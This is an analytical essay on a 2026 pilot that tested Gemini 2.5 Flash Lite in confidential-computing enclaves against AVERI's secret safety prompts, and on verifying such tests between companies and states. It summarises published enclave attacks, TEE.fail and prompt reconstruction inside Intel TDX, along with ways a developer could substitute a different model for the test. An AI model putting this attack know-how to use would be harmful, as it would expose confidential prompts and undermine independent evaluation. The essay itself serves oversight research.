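Two evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with real secrets in 2026. AVERI went first, using prompts from MLCommons, and graded the replies itself. People from AVERI had sat on the working groups that defined the hazards for the MLCommons benchmark, but outside suppliers wrote the prompts under non-disclosure terms, and MLCommons did not share them widely even within those groups. Brundage said that AVERI took no payment for the work, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The Singapore AI Safety Institute then ran a test with private prompts designed to draw out content harmful in Singapore's context. The technical report doesn't explain how the institute graded the answers.

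The pilots used a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor that encrypts its main memory and one NVIDIA H100 with 80 gigabytes of protected memory. MLCommons had already used Google's enclaves to evaluate other groups' encrypted medical-imaging models. The pilots were new in testing a large company's proprietary language model on another organisation's secret questions.

OpenMined calls the model "frontier-class". That is generous, because Google had described it as the fastest and cheapest of the Gemini 2.5 family and had made it generally available in July 2025, a year before the pilots. Its size also made the test easier, because everything fitted on one chip. At 16 bits per weight, a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold at most 40 billion weights, so a model with a trillion weights would need at least 25 chips. Trask, Messing and colleagues name encrypted clusters of chips as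 their next goal, but the 2024 team expected timing leaks in clusters.

Encryption slows the computation down by less than 5 per cent, according to the technical report. This figure comes from a 2023 blog post by Apsey and colleagues at NVIDIA, which makes the H100 chip. The report gives no measurement from the pilots. The figure is plausible for one H100, but it doesn't show the overhead on a cluster.

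AVERI gave Google a confidential report with written findings and some small-scale figures, according to MINT Research, but nobody published a score. Neither MINT Research nor the technical report gives the number of prompts AVERI used, so outsiders cannot judge whether the test was large enough to find rare failures. They also cannot tell how much the secrecy mattered. A comparison with Gemini's results on benchmark prompts that models had already processed would have given some idea.

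The name "double-blind" is also a little misleading. Here it means only that each side's secret stays hidden from the other. In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patients nor the doctors who assess them know who got the drug and who got a placebo. AVERI's graders knew they were marking a Google model, so their expectations could have affected their marks. Graders could be blind in the medical sense too if they marked replies from several models without knowing which model wrote which.

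Since a company can still veto any test, Beers and Toner want legislation to support research that companies would rather decline. Illinois has taken a step towards this. A law signed in July 2026 will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance from 2028 and publish summaries. Carly Tryens, who wrote AVERI's report on the pilot, complains that such rules require security and privacy but give little guidance on how auditors should achieve them.

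The US standards agency, NIST, is working on that question. In March 2026, five months before Google announced the pilots, NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a research agreement between OpenMined and the agency's AI centre, CAISI. They will use PySyft to develop evaluations in which the model, data or benchmark must stay confidential for commercial, data protection or national security reasons. NIST expects the work to inform voluntary standards, including guidance on measuring how much AI raises workers' productivity. The announcement does not name any developer that has agreed to a test.

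## Checking whether the guarantee holds, between companies and between states

The design behind the Gemini test is meant to ensure that an evaluator doesn't have to take the developer's word for anything. A sceptical evaluator would therefore ask who had read the code in the enclave, whether outsiders could rebuild that code, and who vouched for the chip's signed report. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot fell short on all three points.

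### Where the pilot departed from its design

Google ran some proprietary code that was not limited to the approved list of functions. AVERI could not read this code, but knew about it and accepted the setup. Such code could in principle copy the prompts to somewhere Google could read them. The program that served the model exchanged data over a connection that works only inside one machine, so it should not have needed the network. But Trask and colleagues describe nothing that would have stopped it from using the network.

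The operating system has a different weakness. Its source code is open, its expected fingerprints are public, and outsiders have validated its build process. But each build uses private signing keys as an input, so nobody without those keys can produce an identical file. An outsider can confirm that the enclave runs the published version, but can't expose a swap by rebuilding the software, and so has to trust the build process to know what that version contains. Some open-source projects avoid this problem by keeping the signature in a separate file, so it looks fixable.

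The design also calls for each participant to check the chip's report itself, but in the pilot Google's services signed and verified it. Trask and colleagues concede that this requires participants to trust Google more, and they plan to revisit it.

### Who has to be trusted

Trask and colleagues say the guarantee depends on one assumption, that the cloud company and the chip maker will not collude against the user. This is reassuring for an ordinary customer such as a hospital, which Google and Intel have little reason to conspire against. In the pilot, however, the cloud company also owned the model under test, so it had a stake in the result.

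| What the test depended on | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| The model and the code that ran it | Google |
| The machine and the building it stood in | Google |
| The enclave's operating system | Google |
| Signing and verifying the attestation report | Google |
| The processor | Intel |
| The graphics chip | NVIDIA |
| The software for submitting and approving code | OpenMined |

If AVERI relied only on Google's verification service, a dishonest Google could have signed a report describing software that was not running, without needing Intel's help. Nothing suggests that Google did this, and it would have risked a great deal to read one set of test prompts, because it sells the same enclaves to other customers.

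AVERI also took more of the risk. Its prompts sat on a machine owned by Google, which was not supposed to read them. Google's weights never left its own cloud, so it had to trust the enclave only to keep AVERI out. Using a third company's cloud, as the 2024 trial did with Microsoft's, would spread the risk more evenly, but Google would then have to put its weights in a competitor's data center.

The people who vouch for the arrangement are not independent of it either. Of the technical report's 30 authors, 23 work for Google or OpenMined. William Isaac co-wrote both the 2020 framework paper and Google DeepMind's announcement. OpenMined names Google among the early funders and supporters of PySyft, and thanks AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, for helping to guide the software over the years. These ties mean that the first-hand accounts of the pilot all come from participants. They don't make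 the technical claims false, and the report openly describes its weak points.

Isaac and colleagues argue that technical safeguards are a major step forward from contracts and no-logging promises. They have a good case when it comes to accidents. With an ordinary interface, one misconfigured log could accidentally put the prompts into training data. In the pilot, someone at Google would have had to deliberately build a way to read the prompts, probably with help from several teams. The safeguards are a much smaller improvement against a company determined to cheat, because so many of the checks depend on that company.

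### Published attacks on enclaves

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private firm disclosed an attack called TEE.fail. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of the software that manages it. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of the equipment at under $1,000, whereas earlier work had suggested about $170,000. The researchers extracted the secret keys used to certify Intel's enclaves, so they could sign a valid report for a machine with no protection. They also ran AI programs outside any enclave while passing NVIDIA's attestation check. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* notes that the attack works against the latest enclaves from both Intel and AMD. The Gemini pilot relied on TDX, the Intel technology that the researchers broke, and on NVIDIA's attestation.

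The chip makers say that their products were never meant to withstand physical attacks. Intel's 2025 security notice, *TEE.fail*, leaves that position unchanged, and SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated that no software update can repair its current processors, and they advise that users "must ensure they trust their cloud".

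That advice weakens the usual reason for buying an enclave. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain in *AMD SEV-SNP*, a guide to AMD's version of the technology, that customers don't have to trust the cloud company to run the software but must still trust it to look after the hardware. This protection is useful to most customers, because a hacker or rogue administrator may control the software without entering the building. In the Gemini test, however, the company that kept the hardware had a reason to look inside the enclave.

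One partial remedy is to prove where a machine is. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that data-centre operators sign a certificate for each processor's unique identity number. The evaluator compares that number with the one in the attestation, which adds about five milliseconds. Intel offers a similar scheme for its own chips. Both would expose an attacker who passes off a machine in a garage as one in a guarded data centre. Neither helps if the operator is the attacker, a case *TEE Anchor* explicitly excludes. In the pilot, the certificate would only have confirmed that the machine was Google's.

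A second attack needs no physical access. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) showed that someone who controls a server's host software can reconstruct the prompts that users send to a language model inside an Intel TDX enclave. The encryption stays intact, but the main processor leaks traces of its activity while it prepares the prompt, so protecting the graphics chip doesn't help. The prompts are what AVERI wanted to hide. The researchers, some of whom work for Google, notified Intel, Google and several other companies in November 2025, nine months before Google announced the pilot. They also built a defence, a modified version of the software that prepares prompts, and found its overhead acceptable. Trask and colleagues don't mention whether the pilot used this defence, so an evaluator planning the next test should ask about it.

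### Whether the tested model is the deployed one

Even a flawless enclave would prove only that the prompts ran in secret on some set of weights. The developer could still have loaded a more cautious model for the test than the one it deploys.

The simplest protection is to compare hashes of the weights. The enclave computes a hash and puts it in the signed report, and the developer publishes the hash of the weights in its product. A typical hash is 32 bytes, however large the model, and doesn't reveal the weights. But a developer could publish one hash and serve another model, so the servers that answer the public would also have to run in enclaves and give customers the hash of the weights they use. *PAL\*M* (2026) proposes attesting to the properties of generative models on the same kinds of Intel and NVIDIA hardware as the pilot, and again excludes physical attacks. *Verifying International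 Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that sign certificates stating which model produced which output, and notes that a limited version is already open source.

Every update to the weights would also need a new hash. A company that compresses its model to cut serving costs would fail the comparison even if the answers hardly changed. The hash also covers only the weights, not the hidden instructions and safety filters in a product that affect what users see.

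With a zero-knowledge proof, customers would not have to trust the chip. The developer publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them, and later proves mathematically that those weights produced a particular answer. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang generated such a proof for a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, 1,000 answers would take more than ten days of computing. No company could do this for every customer, but a few proofs may be enough. If the public model differs from the tested one, customers could expose the swap by demanding proofs for a few answers they have already received.

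AVERI could have done a cruder check without any new technology by sending the same few hundred prompts to the enclave and to Google's public service and comparing the answers. Some would have had to be hazardous prompts that AVERI was willing to reveal to Google, since a substitute model might behave differently only on hazardous prompts.

### From one chip to many

The Gemini model fitted on one 80-gigabyte chip. A model with a trillion weights would take up 1,000 gigabytes even at one byte per weight instead of two, so it would need at least 13 of these chips. They usually come eight to a server, so the model would also have to span at least two servers.

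Part of the technology for this exists. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how NVIDIA's confidential mode encrypts the links between graphics chips in a multi-chip system. Newer chips also have more memory, about 180 gigabytes each, so six could hold the same model and fit in one server. But Trask and colleagues expect the most advanced models to grow well past a trillion weights, and they have not yet demonstrated a test across many servers. Each extra server adds reports to verify and another machine someone could tamper with.

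### The warhead precedent

Nuclear arms control has a similar conflict between proof and secrecy. An inspector must confirm that the object in a container is a real warhead without learning how it is built. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a solution in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014).

The inspector sends neutrons through the object towards an array of detectors. At detector i, a genuine warhead lets through N_i neutrons on average, and the full pattern of these numbers would reveal the design. Before the test, the owner therefore secretly loads each detector with a starting count of M − N_i, where M is the same for all of them. With a genuine warhead, every detector ends up near

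(M − N_i) + N_i = M

and the inspector sees a blank image. A fake that lets through F_i neutrons gives M + (F_i − N_i), so the differences show up. The starting counts also vary randomly in the same way as real neutron counts, which means that the noise gives nothing away either.

The owner could still cheat by loading the detectors to suit the fake. To prevent this, the inspector tests the object alongside a reference warhead and chooses at random which set of detectors goes with which. Each round gives the inspector an even chance of catching the cheat, so after ten rounds the owner has less than one chance in a thousand of escaping. The detectors contain no electronics that either side would have to trust.

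The method requires a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine, for example one that the inspector picks from a deployed missile. An AI test similarly requires someone to confirm that the tested weights are those of the model in use. The comparison is weaker for copies, because dismantling a warhead leaves a state with one fewer, while a state that submits its weights for testing can keep any number of altered versions.

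### When the two sides are states

A company that cheats an evaluator risks a lawsuit and damage to its reputation. A government can order its companies to cheat and keep its courts from intervening. It also has far more than $1,000 to spend on breaking into a server, and it can work on the break-in for months if the server is on its territory.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a neutral data centre that the rival states build, maintain and guard together. While a country trains or runs a model, its own data centres produce cryptographic commitments to the weights, code and data. The country later sends the actual data, encrypted, to the neutral centre, which checks that they match the commitments, runs the other side's secret tests and releases only the results. This deals with the problem of possession, because neither side controls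 the machine alone. It also helps show that the tested model is the one in use, because the commitments come from the computers that trained or ran it.

Baker and colleagues describe a version in which the two states divide control. The inspecting state supplies and secures the chips, so it can trust the result. The inspected state can limit what leaves by controlling the room around the chips, blocking radio signals and checking people on the way out. If each test returns only pass or fail, 1,000 tests can reveal at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, which is too little to steal a model. A single bit can still be sensitive if the secret test checks whether the model can give details of a particular weapon.

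The origin of the chips is a harder problem. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are American companies, so in a test between the United States and China, one government would have power over the chip maker and possibly the cloud company too. China therefore couldn't rely on the assumption that the two companies won't collude. China could offer chips from Huawei, which has its own version of the technology, but the United States would have the same objection. Inspection can't settle the matter, because according to Harack and colleagues nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip after manufacture, and the techniques that might come close would destroy it. Replacing suspect chips would also be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million NVIDIA H100s would cost $120 billion.

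Both groups therefore suggest moving the checks to separate, simpler devices. A device on the network cables could record a sample of the data passing between chips, and a power meter could show whether the chips were doing more work than their owner declared. These devices don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so rivals could make them together or inspect samples. Harack and colleagues think focused work might produce some of them in several months.

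The two groups disagree about how far to rely on today's enclaves. Harack and colleagues think enclaves could be rolled out quickly if both sides inspect the hardware and monitor it continuously. Baker and colleagues expect current versions to be hackable. Both groups wrote in July 2025, three months before the TEE.fail attack, which supports Baker's view and shows why Harack's condition matters. Brundage co-wrote both papers, so they are not fully independent of each other or of the Gemini pilot.

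A test of a declared model, however secure, reveals nothing about a model that a state has kept quiet about. Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four tasks, adapting a framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog:

- confirm that a state's declared AI work happened as it says
- test whether the declared models and data follow the rules
- look for undeclared work in known data centres
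- look for hidden data centres

A double-blind evaluation does only the second of these four checks. A state that wants to cheat will choose the route least likely to get it caught, so the chance of catching it is roughly the lowest of the four detection rates. If inspectors would detect a dangerous declared model 99 per cent of the time but a hidden data centre only 10 per cent of the time, they would catch a cheating state about 10 per cent of the time.

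For the other tasks, Baker and colleagues propose tracking chips from the factory to their destruction, protecting whistleblowers, interviewing staff and using national intelligence agencies. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for further methods among nuclear inspectors' tools. The measures that rely on people need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical measures until research makes substantial progress. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort.

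These plans cover work that uses thousands of chips for months, roughly what it takes to train an advanced model. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips. A trillion weights could fit on 13, whose power use would fall within the margin of error of any power meter on a large data centre, and Baker and colleagues accept that a model may not need wide deployment to be dangerous. They suggest that secure chips or network devices might eventually keep every copy of a model encrypted, so that it could run only on hardware the inspectors can see. That would work only for models that were under such controls from the start.
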